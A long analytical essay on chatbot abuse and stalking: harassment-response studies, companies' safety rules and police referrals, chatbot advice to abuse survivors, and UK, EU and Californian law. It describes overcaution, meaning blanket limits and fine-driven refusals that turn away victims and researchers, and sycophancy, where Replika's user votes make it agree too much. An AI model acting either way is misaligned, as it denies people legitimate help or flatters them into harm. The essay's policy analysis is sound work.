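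A second automated check would help. If it kept 90% of the dangerous users and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, 81 dangerous users and 500 harmless ones would remain, so about one in seven of those still flagged would be dangerous. But the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 dangerous users. The calculation also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but a crime novelist wrongly flagged by the first might well be wrongly flagged by the second.

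Even when only one alarm in a hundred is right, a company can justify answering the user more carefully, because a harmless user loses little. It can't justify banning the user, let alone sending armed officers to visit them. OpenAI plans a graded response of this kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced on 30 October that warning signs in recent chats would make ChatGPT more cautious about information that someone could misuse.

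### Answering abuse of the chatbot

When a user abuses the chatbot itself, there is usually nobody to locate or warn, and the company mainly has to decide how the chatbot should respond. The chatbot can play along, deflect, rebuke the user or end the conversation.

*A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) is an early comparison of how chatbots and assistants reply to sexual harassment. The researchers wrote 109 typical examples of harassment, based on messages in 600,000 real conversations, and sent them to older rule-based programs, chatbots that had learned from data, and assistants such as Alexa and Siri. They collected 2,441 replies in the summer of 2018. Crowd workers then rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

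| Reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| No answer | 0.445 |
| Rebuke | 0.423 |
| Change of subject | 0.414 |
| Playing along | 0.408 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 |

Raters scored polite refusal highest overall, though Alexa used it only 2% of the time and Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, 17%. The middle of the ranking is less informative, because the averages are close and individual ratings varied widely. Raters thought better of a rebuke after a sexual insult than after a question about the chatbot's gender. After a sexual demand, they slightly preferred an evasive answer to a polite refusal. People aged 45 and over particularly disliked jokes.

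The study is now mostly of historical interest, and workplace manners are an odd standard for judging an AI girlfriend's replies. It also measured which replies observers found appropriate rather than which ones made users stop. Cercas Curry and Rieser say that stopping the abuse should be the ultimate goal. They mention an experiment that recorded users' emotional reactions to different replies, but its participants insulted the chatbot because they were told to.

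Two studies described earlier provide limited evidence about what works. Hostility fell in *Taming Toxic Talk* after the researchers changed the chatbots' approach. Users in Zeng and colleagues' logs often turned hostile after an apology, which is a reason not to apologize after every insult. Playing along gives the user what he wants. A rebuke makes the objection clear but can also gratify him, as it seems to have done for the Replika users who boasted about making their companions beg.

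McGlynn and colleagues report that Replika's developers trained it to object more, using examples of sexism, violence and abuse. The developers said this taught the model "to stand up for itself more" and worked reasonably well in short exchanges, but companion chats tend to be long. Replika also learns from users' votes on its replies, which the company admits can make it agree too much. A man who enjoys insulting his companion is unlikely to vote for its objections, so the votes could undo the training. In 2023 the company planned a feature that would penalise users for mistreating the model.

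### The Brazilian bank that answered back

Bradesco's virtual assistant, BIA, has a woman's name and used to answer harassment meekly. In April 2021 the bank gave it firmer replies, such as "These words cannot be used with me or anyone else", and advertised the change on television and YouTube. Beatrys and Peruzzo (2025) studied the reaction in *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?*. By 10 June the YouTube video had 168 million views, 17,508 comments and more than 44,000 dislikes.

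The researchers analysed the 500 most-liked comments. Many mocked the new replies as an overreaction or as political posturing, and one person threatened to close their account. Beatrys and Peruzzo connect this hostility to Brazil's disputes over gender under President Bolsonaro. Other commenters suspected the bank of using feminism as advertising. That criticism has some merit, because Bradesco itself had chosen both the female persona and the submissive replies.

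The backlash was against an advertisement, so it is weak evidence about whether the replies worked. The commenters may never have harassed BIA, and the most-liked comments may not represent the people who watched. To judge the new replies, researchers would need to know whether users who received them sent fewer abusive messages afterwards.

Beatrys and Peruzzo's article also gives context for the 95,000 offensive messages that BIA received in 2020, reporting that the assistant had handled more than 800 million interactions since 2016. If these were spread evenly over five years, the abusive messages would amount to about 0.06% of a year's interactions. This estimate is rough because an interaction may contain several messages and the bank may have missed some abuse, but it is far lower than the claimed figure of half of all exchanges.

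### Letting the chatbot leave

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps. Anthropic said it did this for the models' possible welfare. It said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but saw the feature as an easy precaution. Claude was to end a conversation only if the user asked it to, or as a last resort after repeated attempts to redirect a persistently abusive user had failed. The user could no longer write in that chat but could immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

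The feature therefore doesn't punish anyone and would hardly slow down a determined abuser, but it stops him from having the last word and makes him start again. If Claude has no experiences, that may be all it achieves, though it barely affects other users.

OpenAI has announced a similar feature for a different reason. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. Anthropic, by contrast, told Claude not to end a chat when a user might be about to harm himself or someone else.

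Both policies are defensible. A man who rehearses a grievance every night may be better off without an attentive listener, and research on venting anger supports ending the conversation. But if he is on his way to her house, the chatbot may be the only one able to talk him out of it. It is therefore probably best to end the conversation early, while he is still brooding, and ending it should never replace human review.

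### The companies' rules

The table summarises the companies' published rules. The entries for xAI, Character.AI and Replika, and most of those for OpenAI, come from McGlynn and colleagues, who read the public documents up to March 2026. The entries for Anthropic come from its usage policy, as revised in September 2025, and from news reports.

| Company | Harassment and stalking | Violent or sexual roleplay | Reports to authorities |
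|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans threats, intimidation and harassment | Bars sexual or violent roleplay with users aged 13 to 17 | Tells police of imminent and credible risks to others |
| Anthropic | Bans harassment and tracking people without their consent | Bans sexually explicit roleplay | Has reported threats, but has no published threshold |
| xAI | Bans spying, stalking and exposing private details | Sets no limits on dark or violent themes in fictional adult sexual content | Reports child sexual abuse material; nothing described for threats |
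| Character.AI | Bans content that harms, intimidates or endangers others | Bans pornography and graphic, realistic violence | None described |
| Replika | Bans threatening, abusive or harassing content | Bans "excessively violent" uploads | None described |

"None described" means that McGlynn and colleagues mention no such rule, so those companies may still call the police.

OpenAI's rules on police reports are the most detailed. Its software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation. The company tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time. OpenAI adopted this looser standard after deciding not to report the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under the newer rules. The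 August 2025 post said that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Under its data request policy (OpenAI, 2026), the company also gives governments user data in response to valid legal demands, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

xAI uses a similarly high threshold for something much less drastic. Its policy tells Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to do things that threaten "severe, imminent harm to others". Grok's instructions also tell it to assume good intent. Waiting for clear and imminent danger makes sense before sending police to someone's home, because a mistake could be traumatic. It makes much less sense before declining to help find a woman's address, where a mistake costs an innocent user a few minutes.

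Character.AI's rule for creators, "Write the Heist, Don't Plan One", allows crime stories but bans real instructions. This is close to judging a text by what a reader could do with it. But the rule covers what users write, not how the model should respond when a scene turns abusive.

McGlynn and colleagues also object to how OpenAI ranks its rules. Nobody can override its rules on child safety, but the rule against abusing or harassing individuals applies "unless explicitly instructed" otherwise. This exception lets someone ask for a comic roast of himself, but a man could also try to use it to get insults about his ex-wife. They want rules on sexual harassment and coercive control to rank as high as those on child safety. If that applied to all fiction, it could stop a chatbot from helping a novelist write a controlling husband. A narrower rule, that nobody can override the ban on helping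 to harass an identifiable person, would deal with most of the danger without restricting the novelist.

### What happens in practice

Some products openly break the written rules. McGlynn and colleagues note that users built companions such as "Girlfriend GPT" with OpenAI's tools, although OpenAI's policies apparently forbid them. Grok has stricter rules on X than in its own app, so a request allowed in the app may be forbidden on X. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025, citing concerns about its effects on teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Adults can still use open-ended chat, and the company has published little about how it moderates their roleplay.

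McGlynn and colleagues call the companies' terms of service "works of fiction" when it comes to violence against women. The phrase is too sweeping, since the researchers had no access to internal systems, and a company may enforce rules it doesn't explain. Some secrecy is also justified, because anyone who knew exactly what triggers a review could avoid it. But that doesn't justify withholding overall figures. A company could publish how many accounts it bans for stalking, how many bans it reverses and how quickly it answers victims, and none of this would help anyone evade detection.

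OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, Rijo writes. This is the only total it has published, and it did not say how many reports concerned threats to particular people, how many led to charges or how the number compared with earlier quarters. Two hundred reports in three months is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, which could mean that OpenAI selects cases carefully or that it misses many. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which figures the reports will contain.

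OpenAI pointed to two arrests as signs that its reports help. One was apparently Zhou's. The other was of a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer says he is not guilty. The lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. The material on Zhou also lacked the replies, according to 凤凰网. Investigators need the replies to judge the chatbot's role, so OpenAI should include them, even when they embarrass the company.

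Less is known about Anthropic's practice. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports to the police within six weeks, including one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Police records show at least nine reports in 2026 about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the threats came up in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic identified the users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were serious. A company may reasonably be cautious about its employees' safety, but if it reports doubtful threats against them, it should explain what it would do about an equally doubtful threat against a user's ex-girlfriend.

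### The cost to writers and private users

Stricter safeguards also affect people who mean no harm. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's October changes limit what ChatGPT tells anyone about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Historians and crime writers will get less detail, even if the same facts are available elsewhere. A blanket limit is easier to enforce than a judgement about each user's motives, and harder for users to talk their way past. But it would be a poor model for stalking because it would also turn away victims.

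Review also intrudes on conversations people believe are private. The Pulitzer Center article describes a woman named Sarah who felt that she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI restricts which staff can see users' chats and how, but a stranger still reads the chats under review. If only one alarm in a hundred is right, 99 harmless people lose some privacy for each dangerous person reviewers find. People who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot. The company might then get no warning about a man brooding over his ex-girlfriend, and a woman afraid of her husband might have nobody to ask.

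These drawbacks are a reason to try automated help before human review wherever possible. A chatbot can suggest that a user talk to a friend or a counsellor without anyone else reading the chat. Reviewers should see the cases where a real person may be in danger, and only as much of the conversation as they need to judge that danger.

### Why refusing is not enough for victims

A chatbot that refuses to help stalkers could still give bad advice to the women they stalk. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, by Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), tested how well chatbots advise people whose partners use technology to monitor, harass or control them. The researchers collected questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora, and chose 193 that covered 17 types of abuse. They put questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7,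 and to Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots built for survivors of partner abuse. In their prompts, they told the models to put the survivor's safety first.

Experts judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% left out a critical safety warning. In eight answers about phone spyware, a GPT model recommended a virtual private network, which hides internet traffic from outsiders but doesn't remove spyware already on the device. A woman who followed that advice might believe that her partner could no longer watch her, and start using the same phone to make plans to leave.

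The missing warnings may be even more dangerous, because when a woman removes a tracking app, the man who installed it may notice and become violent. Some of the 114 survivors in a separate survey worried that the answers did not address such escalation. Others found the answers overwhelmingly long or hard to follow.

The general-purpose models are now several generations old, so current ones may do better. The researchers tested only one answer to each question, which gave the chatbots no chance to ask whether the woman was safe. But a real user would seldom begin by telling a chatbot to put her safety first. Even poor answers from a chatbot may be no worse than the alternatives. Prakash and colleagues cite research showing that search engines and forums often give survivors incomplete or unsafe advice, and they know of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in this kind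 of abuse.

The researchers marked 54 of the 193 questions as possibly coming from an abuser. One was whether any spyware works on particular models of phone. A woman worried about her own phone could ask the same thing, so it is hard to tell abusers from people trying to protect themselves. Because the sample was designed to cover many kinds of abuse, 54 out of 193 is not an estimate of how often abusers ask such questions.

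A chatbot can help victims with many of these questions without knowing who is asking. It can explain how to check a phone for spyware, warn that removing it may alert the person who installed it, and suggest getting advice on a device that person can't access. A stalker who read that answer would mainly learn what his victim might look for, but not how to install spyware. If a man asks for a particular woman's address and says he wants to return her belongings, the chatbot should decline, because giving him any version of the answer would be unsafe if he is lying. It can suggest that he ask a mutual friend to return them.

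## What the law says about abusive chats and about the companies

Repeatedly insulting an AI companion is not harassment in law. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 applies to someone who repeatedly harasses another person, and a chatbot is not a person. Someone who uses a chatbot to help stalk a person commits the same offence as any other stalker. The most serious form, which causes fear of violence or serious distress, carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors need only show that the stalker ought to have known the effect of his conduct, so a chatbot's approval is no defence. American prosecutors likewise charged Dadig and Florence with cyberstalking rather than an AI-specific offence.

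His victim can also sue him. McGlynn and colleagues list possible claims for harassment, misuse of private information, breach of data protection law and defamation. But she would have to identify him and pay for the case, and he might have no money to compensate her.

### Roleplay as a crime

McGlynn and colleagues argue that two English offences that predate AI companions could cover some roleplays of rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it a crime to publish material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. Sending stored text to one other person counts as publishing, and a court has applied the Act to an online conversation between two people. Guidance for prosecutors treats sexual activity that involves a crime as likely to be obscene. Someone who writes a character for rape scenes and shares it with other users could therefore face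 up to five years in prison.

A private chat fits this offence badly, because no other person reads it. McGlynn and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could count as the reader who is corrupted, since companies may train their models on users' messages. The law is about the effect of obscene material on people, so this reading is strained, and they accept that a court would have to be innovative to adopt it.

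The Communications Act 2003 is easier to apply. It makes it an offence to send an obscene, indecent, menacing or grossly offensive message over a public network, even if nobody receives it. The sender must intend the message to be one of these things, or know that a reasonable person would think it was. The maximum sentence is six months in prison. On this reading, a private rape roleplay could be a crime, and so could an ordinary sexual message to an AI girlfriend, which many people would call indecent. Even an insult to a chatbot might qualify if it were vicious enough. A court would probably look for a narrower reading.

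McGlynn and colleagues call prosecutions under the 2003 Act "a real possibility" in one chapter, but say in their summary that enforcement is unlikely. The summary is more convincing, because police rarely use the obscenity law, have other priorities, and would first have to find out about the chat. One interviewee from the technology industry said his company treats users' messages as private and scans them only for child sexual abuse material.

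A user could also object that prosecution would punish a private fantasy and violate his freedom of expression. McGlynn and colleagues answer with *Perrin v UK*, in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a conviction for publishing obscene pictures of lawful acts. They reason that scenes of unlawful acts would get even less protection, though fiction often depicts such acts. But one factor in the decision was that anyone could see the pictures on a free preview page. The case supports prosecuting someone who publishes an abusive character, but gives much less support for prosecuting someone over a chat that only he sees.

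McGlynn and colleagues want the government to review the law and consider banning some of these chats, just as it already bans possession of extreme pornography. Existing offences cover indecent images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones, so a roleplay that produces such images is already a much more serious legal matter than one that is only text.

### The company as an accomplice

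English law can punish someone who helps or encourages a crime, even if the offender would have committed it anyway. Prosecutors must prove that the helper intended to help and knew the essential facts. A court could infer that intent and knowledge if a company built a chatbot for stalkers, but rarely if it made a general-purpose one.

McGlynn and colleagues describe how a prosecution might still succeed if a company learned that many users were getting personalised stalking advice from its chatbot and did nothing. Someone who creates a danger has a duty to take reasonable steps against it, and failing in a legal duty can count as assistance. A court can also find intention if a person foresaw a result as virtually certain. Each step has some support in earlier cases, but combining them against an AI company would be new.

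Until this year, prosecutors usually had to prove that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will" had the guilty knowledge. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, an organisation now commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. Anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the business counts as a senior manager, which might include a head of safety. Prosecutors still cannot combine several employees' partial knowledge to prove guilty knowledge. The section exempts some conduct that takes place entirely abroad, which could matter for American companies.

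RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes a criminal investigation of OpenAI in Florida over a gunman's use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University. The state's attorney general said that if the chatbot were a person, it would face a murder charge. Because it is not a person, prosecutors would have to prove that the mental state required for the crime existed within the company.

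### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, under the supervision of the communications regulator, Ofcom. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks and search engines. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), whether it covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do.

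| Type of chatbot | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lets users share characters or other content with one another, as Character.AI does | Covered as a "user-to-user" service |
| Searches more than one website or database for its answers | Covered as a search service |
| Can produce pornographic images, video or audio | Its provider must check users' ages |
| Talks only to its user, does not search and cannot produce pornography | Not covered |

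The rules on pornography exclude text. McGlynn and colleagues point out that a written incest roleplay, with a picture of a young girl as the character's avatar, would therefore not by itself trigger the age checks. Ofcom has begun to enforce these checks against companion apps. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of Novi, whose service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom notes that even when the Act covers a chatbot, the rules may not apply to everything it generates.

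McGlynn and colleagues covered the law up to 9 March 2026. On 18 March the House of Lords approved several new offences, proposed by Baroness Kidron, for supplying a chatbot that produces certain harmful content. One would have covered tactics for "real world violence" and carried up to five years in prison (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The government opposed the offences and offered a progress report instead, and on 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on them (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The Act became law on 29 April without them, although RPC's article still described them as pending in June.

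Section 248 of the Act instead lets a minister extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulation. The regulations can cover illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include stalking and harassment. They could therefore require a company to assess whether its chatbot helps stalkers, even if the chatbot talks only to its user. They could not cover lawful violent roleplay between an adult and a chatbot.

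No such regulations existed at the end of 2026. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use the power, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to bring regulations to Parliament later that year. Companies that broke the extended rules could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For now, companies can have different duties even when their chatbots pose a similar risk. For example, Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images made by Grok, but could not investigate the separate Grok service in the same way.

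Other parts of the Act deal more directly with images. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) lists a duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours and new offences aimed at AI tools that generate them. These measures could help a woman whose stalker fakes intimate pictures of her, but they would not help if the stalker asked a chatbot how to find her.

### An offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues propose a crime of their own. They compare it with an offence that Kidron put forward on 9 March, which covered a wider range of harmful content but seemed to apply only once a chatbot had produced some. Theirs would punish creating the risk. A person or company would commit the offence by creating, supplying or making available a dangerous chatbot. A chatbot would be dangerous if there were a "substantial risk" that it would generate any of the following:

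- content that causes or contributes to serious physical or psychological harm to a user;
- certain unlawful images, such as sexual deepfakes of adults and indecent images of children;
- a simulation of non-consensual sexual activity, or of sexual activity with a child under 13;
- content that helps or encourages a user to commit a priority offence.

The company would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk. A court could consider its testing before release, any gradual rollout, its age checks, its enforcement of its own policies, and its later fixes. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. Victims could also sue for damages or ask a court to order the company to stop.

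Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that anyone at the company meant harm. McGlynn and colleagues compare this with dangerous driving and selling unsafe food, where the law punishes people for exposing others to danger. They also cite the offence of failing to prevent bribery, which holds a company responsible unless it had adequate precautions. This approach deals with the main obstacle to prosecuting a company as an accomplice, which is that careless design often involves many people and no single person with a guilty mind.

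However, the draft needs to say whether the risk that must be substantial is the risk in a single conversation or the total across all users. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will almost certainly help one of them commit a priority offence eventually, though the risk in any one conversation may be tiny. If the draft means the total, every large chatbot counts as dangerous, and the case depends entirely on whether the company took reasonable steps. That is a vague standard for a crime, although the offence of dangerous driving also relies on a general standard of care.

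The clause on simulated sex would cover any chatbot that helps novelists write rape scenes, but not one that simulates apparently willing sex with a 14-year-old. McGlynn and colleagues say that a company would only have to produce some evidence of its precautions, which prosecutors would then have to disprove. But their draft requires the company "to prove" that it took all reasonable steps, which would normally mean convincing the court that it probably had. The difference could decide the case for a company with incomplete records.

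### California and the European Union

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. As enacted, it requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm;
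- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But all these duties protect the person using the chatbot. SB 243 doesn't require a company to refuse help with stalking, answer a victim's complaint or ban a dangerous user. A woman whose ex-partner used a companion to harass her would have to show that a breach of one of these duties injured her, which would usually be difficult.

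The EU's AI Act comes closer to protecting third parties. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm to that person or somebody else. A companion designed to flatter its user arguably breaks this rule if it talks him into pursuing a woman who has rejected him. But a regulator would have to show that the design was manipulative and seriously impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and agreeing with a man who has already made up his mind may not qualify. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but it imposes no specific duty to prevent stalking.

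Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalise several kinds of online abuse. These include repeatedly using technology to monitor someone without their consent, where serious harm is likely, and publishing a person's private details to incite others to harm them. Florence's use of chatbots to give strangers a professor's address and invite them over resembles the second offence, though a prosecutor would have to prove that the purpose was to incite harm. The directive sets a common minimum for prosecuting users, but does not make chatbot companies responsible for what users do.

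### Victims who never used the chatbot

Jane Doe is suing OpenAI over her former partner's use of ChatGPT, which puts her in a different position from a user who sues over a chatbot's effect on himself. To prove negligence, a victim must show that the company owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her harm.

English law generally imposes no duty to stop one person from hurting another, except on someone who negligently creates a danger that others could foreseeably set off. According to McGlynn and colleagues, chatbot companies might compare themselves to knife manufacturers, who are not liable for stabbings. The researchers point instead to a case in which a court held someone liable for leaving horses unattended in a busy street. The knife comparison is reasonable when a company knows nothing about the user, but much weaker after a victim has told the company who he is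 and what he is doing, as Doe says she did.

She would then have to show that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot. A company sued for negligence can defend itself by arguing that the offender would have done it anyway, although an accomplice to a crime can't. This would be a serious problem in a case like Florence's, because he had harassed women long before he made a chatbot. A victim may do better to claim for particular harm, such as the damage done by reports that a chatbot wrote, than for the whole campaign. The company could also argue that the stalker's own decision broke the chain of causation, but that argument is weaker if stalking was exactly what the company should have expected.

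Someone who sues over a defective product doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. In Britain this kind of claim isn't available for software, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't cover it. The EU's new product liability directive does cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets anyone injured by a defective product claim compensation, including for medically recognised psychological harm, even if they didn't use the product. McGlynn and colleagues regret that the EU withdrew a separate proposal in 2025 that would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output.

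In California, bystanders have been able to sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), which concerned a car that crashed into another vehicle. A victim's product claim should therefore not fail just because she never used ChatGPT, but she would still have to establish that a chatbot is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI over a boy's suicide to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case settled before a higher court ruled on the question.

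A victim suing for negligence might rely on *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI will presumably answer that a chatbot company is not a therapist, even if users treat its product like one. Companies also dispute whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and whether Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content, covers text their own models write. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

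These disputes matter less if the complaint is about what the company did, such as failing to close an account after a specific warning. The court then mainly has to judge how the company handled the warning, whereas it would have to judge the chatbot's words to rule that the chatbot should have given a different answer. The victim would still need to prove that closing the account would have spared her some harm.

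Few victims can afford such a lawsuit. McGlynn and colleagues therefore propose an online safety commission that would take complaints from individuals and could order compensation. Ofcom can fine companies but does not investigate individual complaints about online safety.

### Vague rules and private chats

Smith (2026) reports in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that critics of the Act say its scope is unclear, it causes too much lawful content to be removed and it affects privacy, while supporters say Ofcom is slow and timid. Adding chatbots could make both groups unhappier. The new power applies to any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service does so. Kidron called it "limitless in wording but uncertain in application", and said officials had told her they intended to narrow it later. The government replied that it would consult first and that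 Parliament could reject the regulations. This offers some protection, although Parliament normally can't amend such regulations.

Large fines could also make chatbots refuse too much. If a company risks a penalty for helping a stalker but none for turning away a victim, its safest choice is to refuse both. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to test how their chatbots answer victims' questions as well as stalkers' requests.

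McGlynn and colleagues want companies to track how a conversation escalates, and to refer signs of real violence to the authorities or support services. This would mean routinely scanning private chats. Requiring companies to test models before release and respond to victims' complaints would intrude much less on privacy. Testing doesn't require reading anyone's private messages, and responding to a complaint means examining one account for a specific reason. Lawmakers could impose both duties before deciding how much routine scanning to require.
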